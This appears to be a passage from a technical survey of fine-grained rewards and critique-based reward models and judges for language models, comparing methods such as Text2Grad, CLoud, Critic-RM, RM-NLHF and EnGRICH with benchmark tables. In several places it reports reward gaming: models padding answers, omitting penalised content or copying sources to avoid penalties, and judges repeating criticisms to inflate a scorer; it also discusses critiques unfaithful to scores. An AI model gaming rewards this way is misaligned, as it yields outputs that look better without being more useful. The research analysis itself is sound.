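| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard severity scores | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Standard scores, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the researchers' own scale improved on imitation. They attribute the improvement to its gradual steps, but the reversed version is just as gradual and didn't help. The specific reward values may therefore matter as much as the choice to use dense rewards.

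The scores assigned to each severity level also affect length. With the standard scores, a perfect translation earns zero, and so does writing nothing. With the researchers' own scale, even a critical error earns positive points, so extra words always add reward. This discourages omissions, since each missing word forgoes up to 8 points, but it also encourages padding. Ramos and colleagues note that PPO's limit on updates helps to control this.

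In their experiments on newer English-to-German data, word-level rewards raised COMET22 from 72.18 to 74.66 for Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. The best reward for whole translations raised it only to 72.73. In human evaluation, two translators rated the word-level and whole-translation versions about equally on 200 short texts. On longer texts, the word-level version scored 82.6 out of 100, which was 2.3 points higher than the whole-translation version, and its lead grew with length. This fits the result from the TED talks, where knowing the location of the errors helped little on single sentences.

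### From a written critique to token rewards

The methods so far begin with marks or severity labels, but *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a written critique. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasons about an answer's quality, writes a critique, and then quotes the spans it judges good or poor, based on the critique. In summaries, it may quote at most two of each. Every token in a good span gets a reward of +1, every token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0.

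Wang and colleagues then train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these annotations to write the critique and the list of spans. This reward model processes each new answer during PPO training, but the model being trained receives only the numbers that come from the spans, not the critique.

They tested the method on three tasks. For summarization, they used the same Reddit posts as Scheurer and colleagues and compared the output with human-written references. For code, the table gives the average share of programs that passed their tests on four benchmarks. For general questions, it gives AlpacaEval win rates.

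| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| PPO with one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad, spans without a written critique | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

Text2Grad did best on all three tasks, and it also beat DPO and PPO on code and general questions with a Mistral model. In the fourth row, GPT-4o chose spans without first reasoning and writing an explanation, and the method did worse than a single score on two of the three tasks. Marking spans therefore doesn't reliably help by itself. Writing the critique probably improves the choice of spans, but this comparison removes the reasoning and the explanation together, so it can't separate their effects.

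More labels didn't help either. GPT-4o normally labelled about 30% of the tokens in a summary. When it labelled about 70%, many of them function words, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, about where the model had started. Giving nouns and verbs more weight within a span reduced the score to 0.237, and giving early words more weight reduced it to 0.253. Replacing GPT-4o's feedback with human feedback gave 0.286, only 0.005 below the full method, though Wang and colleagues interpret the difference as an advantage for GPT-4o's annotations.

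The annotations cost only about $73 for all three datasets, and the reward model added 9–11% to training time. Human experts accepted 94% of a sample of the spans for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for general questions. The trained reward model was much less consistent with GPT-4o. On general questions, GPT-4o had marked as poor only 46% of the tokens that the reward model did, and the reward model found only 22% of GPT-4o's poor tokens. On code, these figures were 84% and 71%, probably because test results make errors easier to locate. The method still improved the model's answers to general questions, so rewards can help even when many of the marks are misplaced.

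### Faults that don't fit in a span

Marked spans work least well for omissions. In one Text2Grad example, the critique of a summary of a post about an unpublished novel is that it "omits key information" about the writer's fear of rejection. GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor spans, though the critique didn't describe either phrase as wrong. As with CUT, penalizing those phrases doesn't make the summary mention what it left out. The 2023 study avoided this by using a separate completeness score for the whole answer. That score arrives at the last token, so the credit problem returns for the fault that mattered most to the clinic's reader.

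When annotators disagree about where a span starts and ends, the marks will be either noisy or coarse. If they can agree only on sentences, the penalty for "Thursday" falls on its whole sentence again. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) doesn't need marked spans, because it divides a reward for the whole answer in two stages. It spreads the reward fairly evenly across sentences, so that one impressive sentence doesn't take all the credit, then concentrates each sentence's share on the tokens that matter most. But since it starts from a single score, it can't recover what a critic said about a particular sentence.

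Even spreading also addresses a risk of segment rewards, which is that the model can learn to leave out the kinds of sentences that usually draw penalties. For example, a clinic summary can avoid giving the wrong day by never mentioning one. The model can also learn to copy. The factual reward model in the 2023 study often misjudged sentences that rephrased the passages heavily, so a model that copied the passages' wording would avoid some undeserved penalties. Training on these rewards can therefore make answers more cautious without making them more useful.

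A label such as "factual error" also drops the critic's explanation. In the clinic summary, it marks the sentence as false without showing that the day is wrong or that the notice gives the right one, so the model has to find the correction by trial and error during reinforcement learning. If the model already writes "Friday" in a third of its summaries, those summaries earn more reward and become more common. But if it writes "Friday" only once in a thousand summaries, training will mostly replace "Thursday" with other wrong days before it reaches the right one.

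A capable model can sometimes work out what is wrong with marked words if the mark is in its prompt. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a language model judged its own translations correct, so it left their errors alone. When the researchers gave it human error markings and similar past examples, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and nearly 70% of those edits were correct. A token reward doesn't let the model reason about the mark, because it only changes the probability of what the model has already written.

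## Does a reward model judge better when it is trained on the reasons?

A reward model can also learn from the text of a critique, instead of from marks or numbers derived from it. Researchers hope the reasons will make its scores for new answers more accurate. Most published gains are a few percentage points. They are largest when preference data is scarce, and they can vanish when the reward model starts from a language model that has already learned people's preferences. Language models wrote almost all the critiques in these studies.

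### Three places to put the critique

A reward model can take the critique as input, generate it before scoring, or learn to produce it alongside the preference label. The arrows show the inputs and outputs.

| Design | In training | When scoring a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critique as input | prompt + answer + critique → score | another model writes a critique; prompt + answer + critique → score |
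| Critique, then score | prompt + answer → critique; prompt + answer + critique → score | the same two steps, with the model's own critique |
| Critique as extra target | prompt + answer → score; prompt + both answers + verdict → explanation | prompt + answer → score |

A model that reads the clinic critique, "The day is wrong, and you left out the nurse," only has to learn how much those errors matter, because the critic has already found them. A model that writes its own critique has to find the errors itself. A model trained with the critique as an extra target learns to explain why the refinement beats the original summary, but it scores new answers without reading or writing any explanation.

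### Reading someone else's critique

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested the simplest design. They appended a critique $c$ to each answer and trained the reward model with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l) - m\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with two additions. The score depends on the critique, and the margin $m$ requires a larger lead when the annotator called the chosen answer "significantly better" than when they called it "slightly better".

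People chose the better answer in each of 5,000 pairs, and one of six language models wrote a critique of every answer. The same model also critiqued the test answers, which came from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct when it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. In the Chat Hard category, the worse answer is superficially appealing. Safety tests whether the model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and an answer when it is harmless, and Reasoning covers code and mathematics.

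| Starting model | Who wrote the critiques | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | nobody | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B, base | nobody | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| Command R 35B, preference-tuned | nobody | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
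| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques improved both base models in every category, most of all in Reasoning. The results were less favourable for Command R, which its developer, Cohere, had already trained on a large amount of preference data. Critiques from each of the six critics lowered its accuracy on Chat, Safety and Reasoning. Only Chat Hard improved, with critiques from four of the six. Ye and colleagues describe this as "limited improvement", which understates the losses.

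The Chat scores are odd because most are well below chance (50%). Five thousand pairs were evidently too few for this category, since accuracy reached 91% with 10,000. The rise from 20.1% to 56.7% with Llama 2 7B Chat's critiques is therefore not evidence that the reward model judges well. Its accuracy moved towards chance on Chat and fell to chance or below in every other category.

Ye and colleagues also measured how many ordinary preference pairs would match 5,000 pairs with critiques. It took about 62,000 pairs to match critiques by Command R or Llama 2 70B, and about 90,000 to match those by Command R+, a larger Cohere model. Even 200,000 ordinary pairs didn't match GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The paper's headline claim that one good critique is worth about 40 pairs comes from the GPT-4 Turbo comparison, and the figure for Command R+ is 18. When every pair had a Command R+ critique, the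 advantage shrank as the dataset grew, and at 200,000 pairs reward models trained with and without critiques did about equally well.

Some of the gain is probably the critic's own judgment, since the critic also reads every test answer. Ye and colleagues checked this by asking the critic, Command R+, to score the answers itself from 0 to 10. It was right on only 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs, far below the reward models that read its critiques, and they conclude that critiques do more than transfer the critic's knowledge. But in many of its errors, it gave both answers the same score. The scale may have been too coarse to show which answer it favored, so the comparison may understate what the critic contributed.

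### Writing a critique before scoring

If the reward model writes its own critique, it doesn't need a second model when it scores. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built such a model, called CLoud, in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B wrote a critique of every answer in the preference data, and a smaller Llama 3 model learned to imitate these critiques.
2. The smaller model wrote its own critiques $\hat{c}$ of the same answers, and these replaced the 405B model's.
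3. The researchers added an output layer that produces a score, and trained the whole model on both tasks together.

The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, \hat{c}_w) - r(x, y_l, \hat{c}_l)\big) - \lambda\big[\log p(\hat{c}_w \mid x, y_w) + \log p(\hat{c}_l \mid x, y_l)\big].$$

The first term trains the score. The second maximizes the likelihood of the critiques, which keeps the model able to write them. $\lambda$ was about 1.

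CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of a plain reward model of the same size, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The gain was smaller when the reward models were used to choose among answers. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard prompts, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. CLoud's picks had a higher win rate against a stronger model's answers than the plain model's picks did, by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion.

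Llama 3.1 405B chose the better answer in every training pair, wrote the original critiques and judged the final comparisons, so the pipeline uses no human judgment after the prompts. The win rates therefore measure how well CLoud learned the 405B model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a method that doesn't use a stronger teacher model. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a preference pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average score. The model then either merges the critiques into summaries or rates them and keeps the best two. Most preference labels came from public datasets of human choices. For mathematics, the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones.

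Critic-RM trains on the same two terms, but their balance changes over time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + (1 - \lambda(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}.$$

During the first pass over the data, $\lambda$ is 1, so the model only learns to write critiques. During the second, $\lambda$ falls steadily to 0.1. This is because the model benefits from seeing many varied critiques, but its scoring overfits if it trains on the same pairs more than once. Keeping $\lambda$ constant or reversing the order gave worse results.

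Yu, Chen and colleagues also retrained the earlier designs from the same 70B model on the same pairs, so theirs is the fairest comparison of the designs. The last row shows a much larger reward model from Nvidia that uses no critiques and had different training data.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 70B | 98.3 | 74.5 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
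| Critique as input, 70B | 97.6 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 87.3 |
| CLoud, 70B | 98.0 | 75.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM with ranked critiques, 70B | 97.5 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| Plain, 340B | 95.8 | 87.1 | 93.6 | 91.5 | 92.0 |

Under these conditions, Ye and colleagues' design gained 0.9 points and CLoud 1.2, much less than in their own papers. The starting model here, like Command R, had already been through preference training. Critic-RM gained 4.1 points, but more than half came from the Safety category. Yu, Chen and colleagues use a different critique prompt for each category, and the safety prompt states the rule the test applies, that a response should refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. A plain reward model isn't given this rule, so part of the gain may come from the rule rather than from writing critiques.

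Two other results suggest that critiques improve the judgment itself. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the correct solutions all mark their final answer in one style and the incorrect ones in another, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the style. When the researchers put all the solutions in the same style, the plain model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while Critic-RM's fell by less than a point. Critic-RM also needed only a tenth of the labelled data to surpass the plain reward model.

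The gains were small on human preference data. On the pairwise choices from the 2023 study of marked spans, the plain model agreed with the annotators 58.3% of the time and Critic-RM about 60%. On posts ranked by Reddit users' votes, the plain model reached 65.1% and Critic-RM 66–68%.

Writing a critique also makes scoring slower, because the model generates several paragraphs before it scores an answer, while a plain reward model just reads the answer once. Averaging the scores from many critiques takes even more compute and helps mainly on reasoning. With up to 16 critiques, CLoud gained at most 0.70 points on reasoning and showed no consistent gain elsewhere. For solutions longer than two sentences, accuracy started to fall after eight critiques.

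### Learning to explain the verdict

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, kept the critique out of the scoring path. They asked ordinary language models, some with 8 billion parameters or fewer, to explain why the chosen answer in each pair is better. Such an explanation is called a rationale. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a preference together with its rationale $e$ is

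$$P(y_w \succ y_l,\, e \mid x) = P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; P(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and adding a weight $\gamma$ gives the loss. For the preference, Just and colleagues use DPO, so the language model acts as its own reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l).$$

The weight matters because the two terms are of very different sizes. DPO's loss on a pair starts at 0.69, and a single rationale token with probability 0.5 also contributes 0.69. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss on a rationale of 20 such tokens would start at 20 times the preference loss, and training would mostly teach the model to write rationales.

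Just and colleagues report that rationales let DPO reach the same performance with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, rationales raised the win rate against an imitation-trained model by 8–9%. They also report fewer false statements and less wordiness. When the rationales favored conciseness, the trained model's answers became much shorter. This suggests that the content of the rationales can influence the model's answers, even though the loss doesn't link the two directly.

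Just and colleagues prove that informative rationales reduce the number of examples a model needs. But the model in their proof predicts the preference from the answers and the rationale together, as in Ye and colleagues' design. In Just and colleagues' own method, the model receives the preference as input and predicts the rationale, so the proof gives that method less support than it first appears to.

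The rationales are also guesses, because whoever writes them knows which answer won but not why. Suppose a nurse prefers the refined clinic summary because it tells patients whom to call. A model asked to explain her choice might write that it is clearer and more professional, and training on that rationale would teach the reward model to favor polish. A critique from the nurse would avoid this.

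### When the critique is missing, wrong or unused

A reward model trained on good critiques may have to score answers using worse ones, or none. Ye and colleagues used the same critic for training and testing in each experiment, so their results don't cover this case. Ankner and colleagues tested it by skipping their second step, so that the scoring layer learned from the 405B model's critiques but scored answers using the smaller model's own. Average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. CLoud had gained only 4.65 points at 8B, so the 8B model became less accurate than a plain reward model. Both sizes did worse than a plain reward model at picking among 16 answers.

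*MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers systems that handle images as well as text, instead trains the scoring layer of its critique-based reward model on reference critiques, because a model's own critiques are noisy early in training. Critic-RM trains its scoring layer on critiques filtered using the preference label. New answers have no such label, so their critiques can't be filtered this way. Critic-RM still beat CLoud, and the same model wrote Critic-RM's critiques in training and in use, so a change in critique quality may matter less than a change in which model writes them.

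A wrong critique can lower the score of a good answer. The clearest evidence is that accuracy on Safety fell from 60.0% to 38.8%, worse than guessing, when Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the critiques. Ye and colleagues compared each model's critiques with GPT-4's and found that about 63% of Llama 2 7B Chat's points were accurate, against 77% for Command R+, whose critiques helped. Critiques can therefore be useful even when about a quarter of their points are wrong by GPT-4's standard.

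To deal with wrong critiques, Critic-RM drops every pair on which the model's own scores disagree with the human label. Without this filter, accuracy was poor, especially on Chat Hard. Some of the dropped labels are mistakes, but the filter also removes correct labels that the model misjudges, which are the ones the reward model most needs to learn.

The model can also write a critique that has little to do with its score. Ankner and colleagues give a randomly chosen example in which the 8B CLoud model judged two solutions to an equation whose smallest root is −2. One solution gave −2 and the other gave −1, which isn't a root. CLoud's critique of the wrong solution called −1 "the only valid solution", and its critique of the right one complained that users might not know about negative numbers. CLoud still scored the right solution higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. Under the Bradley-Terry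 formula, that gap amounts to only a 50.4% chance that people would prefer the right solution.

One example can't show that the scores generally ignore the critiques, and the experiment with mismatched critiques suggests they don't, since changing the critiques in training changed accuracy by several points. A more direct check would be to swap the critiques of two answers and see whether the scores change with them. This check isn't possible when the rationale is only an extra training target, because the rationale isn't an input to the score.

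*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, argues that the text alone can't show whether written reasoning produced a conclusion or was added afterwards, and that every existing measure is indirect. *CRoS* (2026) studied models that solve problems, not reward models. It planted hints in the problems and counted how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced it. Training on correct answers alone lowered the rate slightly, from 20.2% to 18.8%, though the rate rose for one of the four types of hint. When training also rewarded reasoning that affected the answer, the rate reached 34.0%.

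Critiques can be useful as text even if the score doesn't depend on them. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of scoring, with little to help anyone improve an answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues have some evidence against this for their own method, Critic-RM. When Llama 3.1 8B used Critic-RM's critiques to correct flawed solutions, about 74% of the results were right, compared with 69.6% using CLoud's.

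### What human-written critiques add

Little of this evidence concerns critiques by people. Ye and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that a small number of human-written critiques gave slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's in early experiments. *MM-RLHF* found no significant improvement from training its reward model to write the human annotators' short notes, so it used enhanced versions of the notes instead. Brief notes may be poor training targets because they leave out what another person would understand. For example, the clinic reader's comment "you left out the nurse" omits the fact that the notice mentions one.

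Human critiques are also hard to use as an input, because a reward model scores too many new answers during reinforcement learning for people to critique each one. A model would have to write the critiques instead, which would bring back the mismatch that hurt CLoud. Human critiques are more practical as examples for a model that then writes its own. *EnGRICH* (2026) does this with HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes people's written feedback on pairs of answers.

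### Compared with newer reward models

Better data or training can help a reward model more than critiques do. By October 2024, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an Nvidia reward model that gives only a score, averaged 94.1% across the four RewardBench categories. Critic-RM, published the following year and built on a model of the same size, reached 91.0% even when it averaged over 32 critiques. The training data differed, so the gap doesn't show that critiques are useless. Yu, Chen and colleagues expect that developers could combine critiques with better training objectives, but did not test this.

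Newer systems tend to drop the separate score. Wu describes models like CLoud and Critic-RM as a mixture of scoring and generative reward models, and notes that purely generative ones have become more popular because they can use the abilities of reasoning models. The judges in *EnGRICH* write a critique and then name the better of two answers, so the verdict is part of the text and they need no extra output layer. Training can then reward the verdict directly, whereas CLoud and Critic-RM learn their critiques by imitation. In either case, a reward for the right verdict does not depend on whether the reasons before it were sound.

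## Can human critiques teach an AI judge to be right for the right reasons?

Developers usually train a generative reward model, or judge, by reinforcement learning on its verdict alone (answer A or answer B). This needs only preference labels, which are plentiful, but a critique with poor reasons gets the same reward as a sound one if both reach the same verdict.

### Training on the verdict alone

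The usual algorithm is GRPO. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, often eight. Each gets an outcome reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and uses the difference to raise or lower the probability of the whole judgment, including the critique.

Suppose the judge compares two clinic summaries, with the refinement as A and the faulty original as B. Of its eight judgments, two pick A because B gives the wrong day, three pick A for its professional tone, and three pick B. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Each of the five correct judgments gets a push of +0.375, so training encourages the remark about tone as much as the remark about the day.

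Reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning is less of a problem in mathematics, because a faulty derivation rarely produces the right number. But a judge that guesses between two options is right half the time. If it finds the decisive fault in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it gets 80% of verdicts right, and a quarter of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

### How many right verdicts have poor reasons?

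Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tried to measure this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They ran several judges on pairs for which people had already written critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, compared each judge's main arguments with the human ones, and the judge's critique counted as flawed if the overlap was too small.

The paper's summary says that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, but its individual figures vary more widely: 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. On mathematics problems, the same models almost never reached a correct answer through an invalid solution.

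A critique counts as "flawed" here if it differs from the human critique, even if its reasoning is sound. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is wrong. The judge calls two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and prefers the better organized one, but the human critic had found historical errors in the one it rejected. However, a critique that identified a real fault the annotator hadn't mentioned would also count as flawed. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators hardly agreed on which passages to fault, so such cases may be common. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored its own critiques. The percentages are more useful for comparing judges than for estimating how often judges reason badly.

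The human critiques come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset usually called HelpSteer3. Annotators compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences in writing, and the label for each pair is the majority's choice. The pairs cover general conversation, code, science and technology, and several languages. Wang and colleagues trained on 36,255 of these pairs.

### Scoring the overlap by hand

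Their method, RM-NLHF, turns the human critique into a process reward, which is credit for giving sound reasons. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, lists the core arguments in both critiques, meaning the reasons strong enough to justify the verdict by themselves. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer. With $m$ matches, $g$ arguments from the judge and $h$ from the human, precision is $m/g$, recall is $m/h$, and the two combine into

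$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{g + h}.$$

Suppose the human critic wrote that B gives the wrong day and leaves out the nurse. The judge wrote that A is better organized, A sounds more professional and B has the wrong day. Only the argument about the day matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so this critique gets 0. If the judge had mentioned the nurse instead of the professional tone, F1 would be 0.8 and the reward would be 1.

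Under the scorer's instructions, if the human critique names a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts. The wrong day probably qualifies, which would reduce $h$ to 1. A critique that names only the wrong day would then score 1, and one that names only the missing nurse would score 0, even though the clinic's reader said that the nurse mattered more.

Wang and colleagues chose this measure after testing the alternatives on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. The simplest alternative, asking a model directly whether a critique was correct, matched the labels on only 49% of the critiques with GPT-5 mini and 73% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measuring the overlap in core arguments raised these figures to 86% and 92%.

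The chosen version, which uses GPT-5 mini, was right on 42 of 49 critiques. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%, and the ranking of the overlap measures depends on a few cases. The scorer's errors are also unlikely to be neutral, because a judge trained on the score for thousands of steps will tend to produce the kinds of critique that the scorer overrates.

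During development, when the score was recall alone, the judge learned to list as many criticisms as it could, and its accuracy on benchmarks fell. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the scorer to give zero for repetition.

### Credit for reasons only when the verdict is right

The full reward for a judgment is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right,} \end{cases}$$

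where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the reasons count. The table applies it with $\lambda = 0.5$ to the eight clinic judgments. Each push is the reward minus the group's average, before GRPO rescales it.

| Judgment | Number | Push, verdict only | Push, with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, names the wrong day | 2 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Right verdict, praises the tone | 3 | +0.375 | +0.25 |
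| Wrong verdict | 3 | −0.625 | −0.75 |

Training still encourages the remark about tone, though only a third as strongly as the remark about the day. It would discourage the remark about tone only if the group's average reward were above 1, for instance if all eight verdicts were right and some had good reasons. A model trained on verdicts alone would learn nothing from such a group, because all eight rewards would be equal.

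Wang and colleagues give no process reward for wrong verdicts because the critiques behind those verdicts were almost always flawed. The measure partly guarantees this result, since the human critique argues for the other answer. Without this restriction, average accuracy across seven benchmarks fell by 0.6 points, and the judge's critiques stopped improving late in training.

### Predicting the reward where nobody wrote a critique

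Only 22% of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, a model called MetaRM predicts the reward. It starts as a copy of the judge's model with an output layer that gives a single number. It reads the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, and learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs to predict the reward that the formula would give. On a pair without a human critique, the reward for a right verdict is MetaRM's prediction or 1, whichever is larger.

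The judge's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update it at every step on fresh critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs before using it on the rest of the data. They tested this by hiding the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. Using process rewards on the half with critiques and outcome rewards on the other half did worse than using outcome rewards throughout, perhaps because the same kind of judgment earned different rewards on different pairs. Using an updated MetaRM on the half without critiques raised average accuracy by about two points over this mixture, roughly matching the result with human critiques for both halves.

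### What RM-NLHF gained

The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% accuracy on the seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained without the process reward. Accuracy rose on all seven, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. (The paper reports an average of 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

The difference was larger when the judges were used to train a model or choose between programs. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with each judge. Four other models compared the answers and preferred those from the model trained with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and those from the model trained with the verdict-only judge 39% of the time, with the rest tied. The winning answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the preference. In another experiment, each judge picked the best of eight programs. RM-NLHF's picks passed their tests 86.0% of the time. The verdict-only judge's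 picks passed 75.0% of the time, which was worse than taking a single program without any judge (77.1%).

The verdict-only judge relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" in its critiques, while RM-NLHF's judge more often wrote "incorrect" or "unusable" and used nearly three times as many different adjectives and verbs.

Giving good reasons didn't make up for a judge's small size, though. A reward model with 8 billion parameters that outputs only a score averaged 68.7% on the same benchmarks, well above RM-NLHF's small judge. With 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF reached 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a score-only model twice its size.

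### Turning critiques into reusable criteria

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a yes or no. *EnGRICH*, a later method, keeps more of the critique's content by using human critiques to train a second model, the rubric generator. This model writes one to five points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. For the clinic pair, these might be "Response B says Thursday, but the notice says Friday" and "Response B leaves out the on-call nurse".

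A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first converts the human critiques into such lists. The rubric generator learns to write the lists from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it can also work on pairs that nobody has commented on. A separate verifier then checks the judge's critique against the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points of each kind, the process score is

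$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that names the wrong day and doesn't mention the nurse scores 2/3. One that names the wrong day but claims that B mentions the nurse scores 2/4, because a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. A right verdict gets a reward of $1 + 0.5q$, so these two critiques would get 1.33 and 1.25, while RM-NLHF would often give critiques this similar the same reward.

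The lists also help when all eight judgments of a pair are wrong, because the rewards are then all zero and GRPO has no signal to train on. EnGRICH picks one of the failed judgments and gives the judge the list of points with the labels, without revealing which answer people preferred. If the judge's revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed judgment, and training raises its probability as a response to the original prompt.

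The rubric generator keeps learning throughout. It gets a higher reward when its lists score critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. On pairs with a human critique, its lists should also rank the critiques in the same order as the list derived from the human critique.

### Gains over verdict-only training

The researchers trained two open models on 60,000 pairs. Of these, 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques, and the other 48,000 had only a preference label. Nearly half of the 12,000 were general conversation, and the rest covered code, other languages, and science and technology. The researchers tested both models on seven benchmarks, which ranged from safety and mathematics to creative writing. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

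| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques and verdicts | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict only (GRPO) | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat RM-NLHF by about three points on both models and was the best of these methods on every benchmark. Training the smaller model to imitate the human critiques made it slightly worse, which is further evidence that brief human notes make poor targets for direct imitation.

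RM-NLHF did no better here than training on verdicts alone. The EnGRICH paper tested its own version of RM-NLHF, with different models and a smaller dataset, so this doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it does suggest that their gain depends on the setting. When each judge served as the reward model for training another model, RM-NLHF again did about as well as the verdict-only judge. The model trained with EnGRICH's judge did better than the other two on three tests of instruction following and open-ended answers.

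To find where the gain came from, the researchers removed parts of EnGRICH from the Gemma training. The table also shows the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques, which GPT-5.5 measured this time using the core-argument overlap.

| Version | Average accuracy | Flawed critiques among right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No process reward | 68.2 | 25.8% |
| No revision of failed judgments | 69.3 | 19.9% |
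| Rubric generator stops learning after the human critiques | 66.7 | 23.0% |
| Process supervision only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1% |

Removing the process reward harmed the critiques most, but accuracy depended more on extending the criteria beyond the human data. The judge was no more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone if the rubric generator stopped learning after the human critiques, or if process supervision covered only the 12,000 pairs in that data. So the accuracy gain required preference labels on other pairs, even though human critiques supplied the starting criteria.

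The human critiques still contributed. The researchers kept the 60,000 pairs fixed and varied how many had critiques, from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Benchmark accuracy and critique quality both improved as the number grew, and even 3,000 helped. The verifier hardly benefited, probably because the base model could already check whether a critique covers a given point.

### Are the reasons really better?

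Measuring overlap with human critiques is a weak test of a judge that was trained to increase it. A better test is whether the critiques help fix an answer. In both studies, another model revised answers using only the judge's critique, and critiques from process-supervised judges led to better results. Programs revised using RM-NLHF's critiques passed their tests 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the verdict-only judge. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than RM-NLHF's on mathematics, code and open-ended questions. In the EnGRICH test, however, each judge also chose which two answers to revise, so better choices may account for some of the gain.

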